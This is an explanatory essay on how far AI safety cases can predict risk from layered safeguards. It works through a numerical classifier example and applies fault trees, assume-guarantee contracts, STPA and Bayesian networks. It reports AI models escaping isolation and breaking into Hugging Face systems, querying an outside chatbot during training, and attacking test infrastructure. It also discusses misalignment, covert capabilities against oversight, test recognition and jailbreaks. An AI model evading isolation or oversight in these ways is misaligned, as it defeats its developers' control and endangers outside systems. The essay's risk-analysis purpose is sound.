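# How Precisely a Safety Case Can Predict Risk When an AI System Has Several Interacting Safeguards

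## Safety cases, safeguards and the problem of prediction

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before a major decision such as whether to start operating. Since about 2024, AI developers and governments have taken up the idea for the most capable AI models. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator.

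A publicly available AI model usually has several safeguards. The company trains the model to refuse certain requests, uses other software to screen inputs and outputs, and bans people who abuse the service. Anyone writing a safety case for such a system has to predict the combined effect of these safeguards, and it is unclear how precise that prediction can be.

### What goes into a safety case

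Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). A safety case requires the company to argue that its own system is safe enough, and the system is assumed to be unsafe until the company does so convincingly.

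Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, and they sketch what each might look like for an AI model.

- **The claim** (they call it the objective) is about outcomes. "We followed the standard" and "we ran the best available tests" don't qualify. In their sketch the developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable risk, where unacceptable means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
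- **The scope** gives the conditions under which the claim holds. Here, anyone with a free account can use the model, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved past a set margin.
- **The evidence** includes test results, expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous, a forecast of how later add-ons might improve the model, and a report from outside red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.
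- **The argument** explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. In the sketch it runs: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because serious harm would take certain capabilities, and the tests show that the model lacks them.

It is easy to leave out the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI safety case that claims the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and then presents the evidence without explaining why it suffices.

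The evidence in the sketch also falls far short of supporting its claim. The claim specifies a figure of one in ten million per year, but nothing on the list of evidence measures anything on that scale. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't vouch for its soundness, but a real case with a number in its claim would have to show how its evidence supports that number.

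Critics have long objected to safety cases, usually on the grounds that they give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

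Feakins and colleagues complain more specifically that AI safety cases mostly examine a finished model at the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and its test results are only part of the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, partly addresses this complaint. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

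### Safeguards, and why developers layer them

A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the risk from an AI system. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes five practices now in use. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. They train the model further, for instance to refuse harmful requests. They also monitor use, control who gets access, and run evaluations before release to help decide whether to deploy the model.

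Classifiers, programs that sort text or behaviour into categories such as harmful and harmless, do much of the monitoring. People then review suspicious activity and can close accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warns users that they may lose access if they circumvent its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one such ban. Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank and the cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted it. Such bans come after the misuse has begun, sometimes long after.

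Why not build one very good safeguard? The trouble is that the same knowledge often serves attackers and defenders. A request to find the flaw in a piece of software might come from a thief or from the person who maintains it, and a filter strict enough to stop every thief would stop a great many maintainers too. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) accepts this openly: no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without badly hurting defensive work. So the company leaves each safeguard somewhat loose and uses several at once. This is defence in depth. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* uses the picture of stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, which together help to prevent accidents. (The page is about robots, but the picture carries over.)

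OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, is a current example of a developer setting out its layers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, lists four:

- alignment, meaning that the model itself behaves as its developers intend;
- isolation, which limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach;
- blocking safeguards, which judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones;
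- monitoring and response, which look for abnormal behaviour, investigate it and step in if necessary.

If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can intervene. The mix of safeguards changes over a model's life. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment. After public release, it relies on alignment, classifiers and later investigations, in which AI agents and people look for abuse across many accounts.

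In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone would not contain a highly capable model, and it now monitors its frontier models in almost all internal and external uses.

### A running example

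Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose AI assistant to anyone who opens an account. The developer worries about people who want help breaking into computer networks, so it has deployed five safeguards. A set of safeguards deployed together in a fixed order is called a stack.

| Safeguard | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Scores the user's message and blocks it above a set threshold | Before the model answers |
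| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | As the model answers |
| Output classifier | Scores the answer and withholds it above a set threshold | Before the user sees the answer |
| Human review | Staff read conversations that either classifier has flagged | Hours or days later |
| Account bans | Staff close accounts that they judge abusive | After review |

Suppose the developer writes 1,000 harmful requests and uses them to test each of the first three safeguards with the others switched off. The input classifier lets 100 through, so its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to stop, is 10%. The model answers 200 despite its training, a miss rate of 20%. Testing the output classifier requires harmful answers, so the developer takes 1,000 from a version of the model without refusal training. The classifier passes 50 of them, a miss rate of 5%.

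A safeguard's miss rate depends on the cases used to measure it. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's progress report on the model it released that September as GPT-6 Astra, the model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The miss rate of refusal on those tests therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. These are hard cases, because a jailbreak is a prompt built to get around safeguards. The miss rate could be much lower on ordinary harmful requests, and much higher on jailbreaks that nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

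Now the developer of the imaginary assistant switches on all three safeguards and sends the 1,000 requests again. This time, 20 requests produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every safeguard fails to stop, is therefore 2%. Multiplying the separate miss rates of 10%, 20% and 5% would have given 0.1%. That is a composed estimate, a figure for the whole stack calculated from tests of its parts. Here it is twenty times too low, because multiplying works only if the safeguards fail independently.

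Human review and account bans are harder to include in this calculation because they act after the user has the answer, and a ban stops only later requests. These two safeguards add little except deterrence if a single answer is enough to do the damage, but they might matter more than all the other safeguards if the user needs fifty answers over two weeks. The developer therefore has to decide whether to count misses per request or per whole attempt before a joint miss rate for all five safeguards is meaningful.

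A safety case also has to define what counts as stopping an incident. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. Isolation clearly failed to stop the model. Whether the safeguards as a whole failed depends on how much harm a model could do in two and a half hours, which in this case was apparently not much.

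An interaction occurs when the effect of one safeguard depends on whether another is present, or on how users respond to it. Real safeguard stacks contain interactions by design. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so the flagging changes how often the model refuses.

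If the imaginary developer copied this feature, its 20% miss rate for refusal training would no longer describe the deployed assistant, because that test ran with the classifiers off and no flags on any account. This interaction reduces risk, but others could increase it. For example, refusal training might teach the model to give vague, partial answers instead of blatant ones, and an output classifier trained on blatant answers might miss the vague ones.

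### Why the stack is hard to predict

The 20 requests that got past all three safeguards in the imaginary test probably had something in common. A request in a rare language, or one that looks like routine maintenance work, can get past both classifiers and the model for much the same reason. The third safeguard then adds less protection than its own miss rate suggests. Changing one safeguard can also affect how well the others work, as the vague answers show. Testing each safeguard separately, however carefully, does not measure either effect.

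The 1,000 test requests are fixed, but real attackers adapt. A person whose message the input classifier blocks can reword it, split the task into harmless-looking pieces, or open a second account. The operators of the fake think tank tried to hide that they were Russian. OpenAI tries to account for such adaptation by hiring red teams to attack all of its defences end to end, as a determined adversary would, and by rerunning old jailbreaks to make sure they still fail. But a rerun covers only the tricks that somebody has already found, and a red team is a small sample of the people who will eventually try to get past the safeguards. A safeguard that works can also make its own measured miss rate out of date, because the attackers it blocks change their methods.

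The last difficulty is that a deployed system differs from the one the developer tested. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that these figures come from tests without cyber safeguards, "not normal production use". Based on later testing, it also believes that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, those safeguards were not fully in force where the incident happened.

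Even a test of the full production stack would become outdated. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first and plans to keep adjusting them to reduce the interruptions. Some months after launch, the thresholds in use may differ from those the safety case describes.

The developer of the imaginary assistant would presumably like to claim that its stack lets through 2% of harmful requests. It measured that figure fairly, on the assembled stack, with requests that it wrote itself. A reviewer has to ask whether the figure will hold in public use, where safeguards may fail together, users adapt, and conditions differ from the test. If it won't, the same evidence might still support a weaker claim: an upper limit on the risk, a ranking of this stack above a simpler one, or only whether each safeguard raises or lowers the risk.

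## Deciding how strong a claim to make

The imaginary assistant's combined safeguards let through 20 of 1,000 harmful test requests. A safety case for this assistant could make at least four kinds of claim, which commit the developer to very different things.

| Type of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Point claim | The stack lets through 2% of harmful requests. | A sound measurement that comes out clearly higher or lower |
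| Bound | The stack lets through no more than 3% of harmful requests like the ones in the test. | A sound measurement above 3% on such requests |
| Comparative claim | This stack lets through fewer harmful requests than a cheaper design with a stricter input classifier and no output classifier. | A trial on the same requests in which the cheaper design does as well or better |
| Tendency claim | Closing an abuser's account reduces the number of harmful answers that person gets, if new accounts are hard to open. | A trial, with new accounts hard to open, in which closing accounts makes no difference or makes things worse |

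### What each claim needs, and what it is good for

A point claim gives the risk a specific value. To support one about public use, the developer needs a sample of requests that resembles what real users send, in roughly the right proportions, but it wrote its 1,000 requests itself. Even for requests like the ones it wrote, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Few decisions need a point claim. It is mainly needed when overestimating the risk is as bad as underestimating it, such as when weighing the harm from missed requests against the harm from blocking legitimate users.

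An upper bound is easier to support than a precise estimate because the developer can make pessimistic assumptions where it lacks data. The test results rule out a miss rate much above 3% on similar requests. To extend the claim to requests from the public, the developer can add an assumption, such as that real attackers succeed at most three times as often as the test requests did, and claim a miss rate of at most 9%. The assumption is then part of the claim, and a reviewer can challenge it.

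Testing a single safeguard is sometimes enough to set an upper bound on the joint miss rate. The input classifier checks every message first, and it let through 10% of the test requests. The joint miss rate on those requests therefore can't exceed 10%, however badly the other safeguards fail together. The composed estimate was far too low, even though it used more of the evidence.

To show that a system meets a release threshold, a safety case needs at least an upper bound on the risk. How precise the claim must be depends largely on how close the estimated risk is to the threshold. Suppose the company's policy allows release only if fewer than 2.5% of such requests get through. The estimate of 2% is below that, but the data can't exclude 2.9%, so a careful board would have to refuse release or pay for more testing. (Four times as many requests with the same share of misses would lower the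 upper limit to about 2.4%.) If the threshold were 15%, the crude bound of 10% would be enough.

For a comparative claim, the developer tests both designs on the same requests. Faults in the requests partly cancel out, but only if they affect both designs alike. Requests that are too easy, for example, make both designs look better than they should. If every request is in English, however, a design whose classifiers work badly in other languages will have an unfair advantage. A comparison is enough for choosing between two designs or checking whether a recent update did any damage, but it gives no evidence that either design is fit for release. OpenAI's jailbreak results are good evidence that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing jailbreaks like those in the tests, but poor evidence of how many real attackers Astra would stop.

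In a tendency claim, the developer predicts only the direction of a safeguard's effect under stated conditions. The developer supports the claim by explaining how the safeguard works and running a trial in which the effect goes in the predicted direction. Such a claim can help in deciding which safeguards to build and what to monitor after release. In the running example, it may be the strongest claim anyone can support for human review and account bans, which act too late to appear in a test of single requests.

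The four types of claim can't be fully ranked by strength. A point claim implies a bound, and two point claims imply a comparison, but two bounds do not. If one design lets through at most 3% and another at most 10%, the second could still be safer. A comparison doesn't imply a bound either, because both designs could be very unsafe.

### Why direction is easier to predict than amount

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill addressed the general form of this problem by distinguishing two ways in which causes combine. Sometimes we can calculate the combined effect from what each cause does alone. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up as far north and as far east as the two forces would have carried it separately. But other effects have to be observed. Nobody could have worked out the properties of water from those of hydrogen and oxygen without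 combining the two gases.

A composed estimate treats safeguards like Mill's forces, whose separate effects add up. (Miss rates multiply, but their logarithms add, so the idea is the same.) The safeguards in the running example don't combine that simply, which is why the composed estimate failed. They aren't much like hydrogen and oxygen forming water either, since the input classifier blocks the same requests in the assembled stack that it blocked alone. Mill thought the additive case was the normal one, and pointed out that even water fits it in one respect, because it weighs as much as its hydrogen and oxygen. The practical problem for a safety case is to find out which properties a safeguard keeps when it joins a stack.

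Mill also argued that causal laws must be "stated in words affirmative of tendencies only", because other causes can always counteract the one a law describes. A book on a table doesn't fall, because the table holds it up, but gravity still pulls on it with full force. So a tendency in Mill's sense is more than a statement of what usually happens. The notion applies only where a cause keeps acting in the same way when other causes are present. An output classifier that catches blatant answers and misses vague ones doesn't meet this condition, because its effect depends on how refusal training has changed the answers.

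The philosopher Nancy Cartwright developed Mill's idea in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989). She argued that people who say aspirin relieves headaches are crediting it with a fairly stable capacity that it carries from one situation to the next, not claiming that it always or even usually works. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she added that capacities produce regular, countable results only inside what she called a nomological machine, a stable arrangement of parts sheltered enough from outside disturbance to keep behaving the same way.

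A safety test is a machine in Cartwright's sense. The developer fixes the requests, the thresholds and the version of the model, and gets a result of 2%. On Cartwright's view, that figure belongs to the arrangement, and the developer has no particular reason to expect it elsewhere, though the classifier's capacity to catch harmful requests might well carry over. There is less evidence of a stable capacity for a classifier than for aspirin, which has been used for more than a century and whose workings pharmacologists understand fairly well. A classifier may be a few months old, its makers may only partly understand why it works, and attackers are trying to defeat it. The developer therefore has to argue in the safety case that the classifier has a stable capacity at all.

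Cartwright also discusses causes that can both raise and lower the same risk. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too, so whether the pill raises or lowers a woman's risk of clots depends on her circumstances. Safeguards can presumably also raise risk in some ways and lower it in others, and one safeguard can even reverse the effect of another. A safety case therefore needs evidence of whether a safeguard raises or lowers risk, as well as by how much.

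In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that when a great many connected factors produce an outcome, nobody can gather all the facts needed to predict particular events, but a theory may still predict the general pattern. His main example was evolution by natural selection. Biologists can't use it to predict which species will appear next, but they can use it to rule out some events, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings. Hayek also wrote that statistical methods cope with large numbers by treating the individual elements as if they had no systematic connection with one another. This criticism fits the composed estimate well, because the connections are most of the problem in a complex system.

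For the imaginary assistant, a prediction of Hayek's kind might be that people blocked by the input classifier will drift towards whatever kind of request the safeguards handle worst. The developer can predict this without knowing who will do it, when, or what the requests will look like. The prediction rules out blocked attackers sending the same messages forever.

Hayek was thinking largely of societies and minds, though, where nobody can collect all the data or rerun history. An AI developer can log conversations and replay the same request against two versions of its stack. Hayek's argument is a good reason to expect to predict only general patterns in what attackers will do, but a much weaker reason to give up on measuring a classifier.

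### Can anyone test a tendency claim?

The main objection to tendency claims is that they may be too weak to test. Suppose the developer claims that account bans reduce misuse. The developer can credit the bans if misuse falls, but if it rises, the developer can say that it would have risen even more without them, or that some other cause interfered. Hayek admitted that theories of complex phenomena are harder to refute than theories of simple ones, and he thought science would have to accept this, though a regulator may be less willing to accept claims that are hard to refute.

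The usual reply is that a developer can make the claim testable by stating its direction and conditions in advance. For example, "bans reduce misuse" could become a narrower claim about a service where each new account requires a payment card that nobody has used there before. The claim would be that people whose accounts staff close will get fewer harmful answers over the next 30 days, across all their accounts, than similar people whose accounts stay open. The developer could test this by comparing people just above the threshold for closing an account with people just below it. If the card rule is working and both groups get the same number of harmful answers, the claim is false, and the developer can't explain the result away by citing causes it didn't name in advance.

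This reply mostly works, but only if someone can check the conditions without looking at the outcome. Otherwise the developer can always decide afterwards that the card rule must have been failing. A long enough list of conditions would also make the claim useless, since public use might never satisfy all of them at once.

Another difficulty is that the claim that bans reduce misuse is true even if they prevent only one harmful answer in 10,000. If a decision depends on the reduction being large enough to matter, the developer has to claim a minimum effect, such as a fall of at least a fifth, and needs evidence for that lower bound.

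Establishing the direction of a change in risk can also take many tests. Suppose a new version of the stack lets through 10 of 1,000 requests, and the old version let through 20 of a different 1,000. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve. Sending the same requests through both versions would usually settle the matter with fewer tests, which is another reason to prefer direct comparisons.

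### What developers claim in practice

The overall risk of a frontier model usually can't be quantified. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area. It argues that better methods would reduce uncertainty and therefore the need for large safety margins.

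As of mid-2026, established evaluation methods still can't give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. One reason is that testing shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst behaviour found, but the people deciding on release want to know that it is no worse than some limit.

OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. This is most serious for point claims and bounds, because a figure measured on the last model may be a poor guide to the next one. A comparison between the two models is less affected, since the developer can rerun it.

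Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grades its claims in words. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had by July 15, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. In the report, Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings. It argues, for instance, that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

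Terms such as "very unlikely" avoid false precision, which is useful given how imprecisely risk can currently be measured. But they set a bound on risk only if readers know which probabilities they exclude. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean at most 1% and another takes it to mean at most 10%, both can accept the same claim even though their upper bounds differ tenfold.

A change of grade is also hard to interpret. In October 2025 Anthropic called the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic graded the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, explaining that disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. A reader can't tell from this whether Anthropic's best estimate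 of the risk went up, or only the highest risk it considered plausible.

People can also agree that a risk is "low" and disagree about what follows, because the word doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed another part of the same document with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

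The graded claims about misalignment received a less thorough review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only the report can check whether its argument is coherent, but not the measurements behind it.

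### How the graded claims combine

The LessWrong forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* sets out Anthropic's formal scheme for getting from its eight claims to an overall grade. Anthropic divides the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts: harm through eight pathways it has identified, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers; harm through pathways nobody has thought of; and harm from misalignment that someone has engineered deliberately. Anthropic argues separately that each of the last two parts adds little. The post finds both arguments unsatisfying, and in its view the one about unforeseen pathways amounts to Anthropic having tried its best to think of some.

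The harm through the eight identified pathways then divides again, by kind of misalignment. "Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment only on particular ones. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors, which are roughly these:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share of harm that gets past Anthropic's defences |
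|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No grade | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with the harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

This layout makes the scheme's weak points easy to find. Anthropic has already seen the known misalignment happen, so there the safety case depends entirely on the harm being small and the defences working. For severe, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic has only modest confidence that it could limit the harm, so the case depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment probably isn't there. Because the estimates are words rather than numbers, combining them takes judgement, and two careful people could disagree about what "very low" times "somewhat low" comes to.

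Multiplication also raises the problem of dependence that spoiled the composed estimate. Anthropic handles this correctly in arguing that its defences would probably limit most harm from its own internal use of the models. The argument has four steps: a misbehaving model would probably make more than one attempt; if so, some attempts would probably happen where Anthropic is watching; if so, the company would probably notice at least one; and if so, it could probably step in. Because each step assumes the previous one, multiplying the four probabilities is legitimate whether or not the steps are related, provided that Anthropic judged each probability on that assumption.

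Claim 3 is more doubtful. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence and grades each as showing only that severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". Four modest lines of evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. The LessWrong post accepts the conclusion based on all four, but finds one weak by itself. That line draws on experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model, and Anthropic has become less confident in it since the break-in at Hugging Face.

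However, much of this evidence depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic repeatedly reasons that it has looked for signs of some kind of misalignment and found none, and that this is evidence that there is little to find. That reasoning works only if a misaligned model couldn't hide the signs. If Claim 1 is false, much of the support for Claims 2, 3 and 4 weakens together, just as a single request in a rare language can get past two classifiers and a refusal-trained model.

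Anthropic evidently knows this. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and another is that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. But a reader can't tell from a list of limitations how much each grade would have to change if one of them turned out to be real. A reviewer could reasonably ask Anthropic to grade Claims 2, 3 and 4 again as if Claim 1 were false.

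## Mapping how safeguards depend on one another

Anthropic sets out how the claims in its argument about misalignment fit together, so a reader can see that much of the argument depends on Claim 1. The developer of the imaginary assistant needs a similar map of its safeguards. Engineers have several methods for drawing one, all of which start from the parts of a system and work towards the behaviour of the whole. Other industries have long used these methods, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that few people have applied them to frontier AI.

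### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an event that could lead to harm and branches into what might happen next. For the assistant, it starts with a harmful request. The input classifier blocks the request or lets it through, the model then refuses or answers, and the output classifier withholds the answer or passes it. Only one path ends with a harmful answer reaching the user.

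To assign probabilities in the tree, the analyst needs the chance of each outcome given everything that happened earlier on the path. Suppose the logs from the combined test show that 100 of the 1,000 requests got past the input classifier, that the model answered 34 of those, and that the output classifier passed 20 of the 34 answers. The miss rates along the path are 10%, 34% and 59%, which multiply to the observed 2%. In separate tests, refusal training missed only 20% and the output classifier only 5%, so requests that got past one safeguard were evidently much more likely than average to get past the next. But the developer has the correct figures only because it had already run the assembled system. With the figures from the separate tests, the same tree would give the composed estimate of 0.1%.

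In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, from the outcome to avoid, called the top event, back through its possible causes. The causes are joined by logic gates, where an AND gate means that all of them must occur and an OR gate means that any one is enough. In the assistant's fault tree, the top event is a harmful answer reaching a user, and an AND gate below it joins the three misses.

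Drawn this way, the tree suggests that three separate things have to go wrong. Now suppose the developer reads the 20 requests that got through and finds that 19 were in languages that neither the classifiers nor the refusal training covered. No other requests in the test were in those languages. The developer also remembers that its engineers built both classifiers on the same small language model, so that a weakness in that model could blind both. Engineers call such conditions common causes. Once they are in the tree, the analyst can apply the ordinary rules of logic to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that can produce the top event:

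- a request in an uncovered language;
- a weakness in the shared language model, together with a failure to refuse;
- a miss by the input classifier, a failure to refuse and a miss by the output classifier, each for its own reason.

A single cause is now enough to defeat the stack, and the developer can see this without knowing any probabilities. The developer can also see that covering more languages would remove most of the misses, while improving the classifiers on English requests would hardly help.

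*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. This works if people can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think that assumption suits engineered systems with well-understood components much better than language models in open-ended use.

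The example supports them, since the uncovered languages were added to the tree only after somebody read the failures. If a fault tree omits a cause, the calculated risk is usually too low, and nothing in the tree shows that the cause is missing. Standard fault trees also leave out the order and timing of events, so they are poorly suited to account bans.

### Contracts between the parts

In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a calculation that failed above a certain horizontal speed. Ariane 5 exceeded that speed earlier in its flight than Ariane 4 ever had. The software's reliability depended on an assumption about the rocket's speed, and nobody had checked whether it held for Ariane 5.

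An assume-guarantee contract records such an assumption in writing. Computer scientists developed the idea in the early 1980s to reason about programs whose parts run at the same time. Each contract specifies what a part will do if the rest of the system meets certain conditions. The analyst then checks whether the other parts' guarantees satisfy those conditions. If they do, the parts are safe to combine, and an engineer who later replaces one part needs to check only the contracts that involve it.

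Three contracts for the assistant might read as follows.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Answers resemble those of the model without refusal training | It misses at most 7% of harmful answers |
| Human review | The classifiers flag at most 500 conversations a day | Staff read every flagged conversation within a day |
| Delivery software | The output classifier returns either a score or an error | No answer reaches the user without a passing score |

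The first contract's assumption is false because the deployed model has refusal training and may give vaguer answers than those in the classifier's test. The developer can discover this by reading the table, before anyone gets a harmful answer. But the developer can't learn the classifier's real miss rate from the table, because a contract doesn't specify what happens when its assumption is false.

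The delivery software is ordinary code, so engineers may be able to prove that it always runs the output classifier, though not that the classifier is always right. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, looked at five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They want AI developers to do the same, but concede that the opacity of current models makes firm guarantees hard to get. For now, such guarantees are mostly available for the software around the model.

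The assumption is usually the weak part of a contract for a trained component, because nobody has a definition of "resemble" that reliably predicts whether a classifier will work on new answers. Contracts can also be circular, with each assuming that the other holds. Suppose engineers retrain the input classifier every month on requests that reviewers have confirmed as harmful. The classifier keeps up with new kinds of misuse only if they are found by reviewers, who see only what a classifier has flagged. Both could therefore miss a new kind of misuse. To break the circle, the developer needs an independent way of finding misuse, such as having staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

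### Accidents in which every part works

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that sensors in the legs detected the jolt as the legs unfolded, and that the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses the case to argue that safety analysts focus too much on broken parts. Analysts use her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for accidents that arise from how parts control one another and exchange information.

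The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software. The drawing includes the actions each controller can take and the information it receives. The analyst then considers four ways each action could lead to harm. The table applies these four ways to the decision to close an abusive account.

| Way of causing harm | Example |
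|---|---|
| The action doesn't happen | No classifier flags the conversation, so staff never see it |
| The action happens when it shouldn't | Staff ban a security researcher who has been reporting jailbreaks |
| The action comes at the wrong time | Staff close the account after the user has all fifty answers |
| The action ends too soon or goes on too long | The ban expires after 30 days and the user comes back |

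The last step is to work out how each of these could come about. Suppose the assistant's reviewers can read 500 conversations a day and the classifiers flag 400. After a worrying incident, the developer lowers the input classifier's threshold to block more requests, and the number of flags rises to 600. The classifier now catches more and the reviewers work as fast as before, but a backlog grows by 100 conversations a day. After 30 days it reaches 3,000, which is six days' work. Staff would once have closed a persistent abuser's account the next day, but now the abuser has about another week to look for requests that still get through.

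STPA helps with tendency claims, although it gives no probabilities. Here the analyst has found that a stricter classifier can give abusers more time when review is close to capacity, so the developer can monitor the backlog.

The analyst has to know the real control structure, including informal habits that may not be documented, such as clearing the easiest cases first. The results also depend on the analyst's imagination, so two teams could produce different lists of scenarios. There would be no test of whether either list is complete, and no figures for deciding which scenarios deserve the most attention.

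### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. In the assistant's network, "uncovered language" might be one variable, with an arrow to each of the three misses. Once the language of a request is known, the network treats the three misses as independent.

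Adding this variable removes most of the error in the composed estimate. All 19 requests in uncovered languages got through. Without them, the miss rates from the separate tests fall to about 8.3% for the input classifier, 18.5% for refusal training and 3.2% for the output classifier. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, or about half a request among the remaining 981. The network therefore predicts 19.5 harmful answers, compared with the 20 the developer observed.

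The developer can also use the network to estimate the joint miss rate under different conditions. The rate would be about 5% if 5% of harmful requests in public use were in uncovered languages, and about 0.05% if the safeguards handled those languages as well as they handle the others. The developer could not infer either rate from the overall test result of 2% alone.

The accuracy of these predictions depends on the network's structure and the figures in its tables. Somebody had to notice that language mattered before it could be included, and the evidence that such requests always get through is based on only 19 requests. If the true rate were 90%, all 19 would still get through about one time in seven.

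The tables also grow quickly. A variable with seven yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 128 combinations. Analysts often reduce the work with formulas that assume each cause acts separately, but that assumption may not hold for interacting safeguards.

A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Retraining the input classifier each month creates one, because the classifier affects what reviewers see and the reviewers affect its next version. An analyst can avoid the loop by drawing a separate copy of the network for each month, with arrows from one month to the next, but each copy may need its own probabilities.

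### Checking defences in pairs
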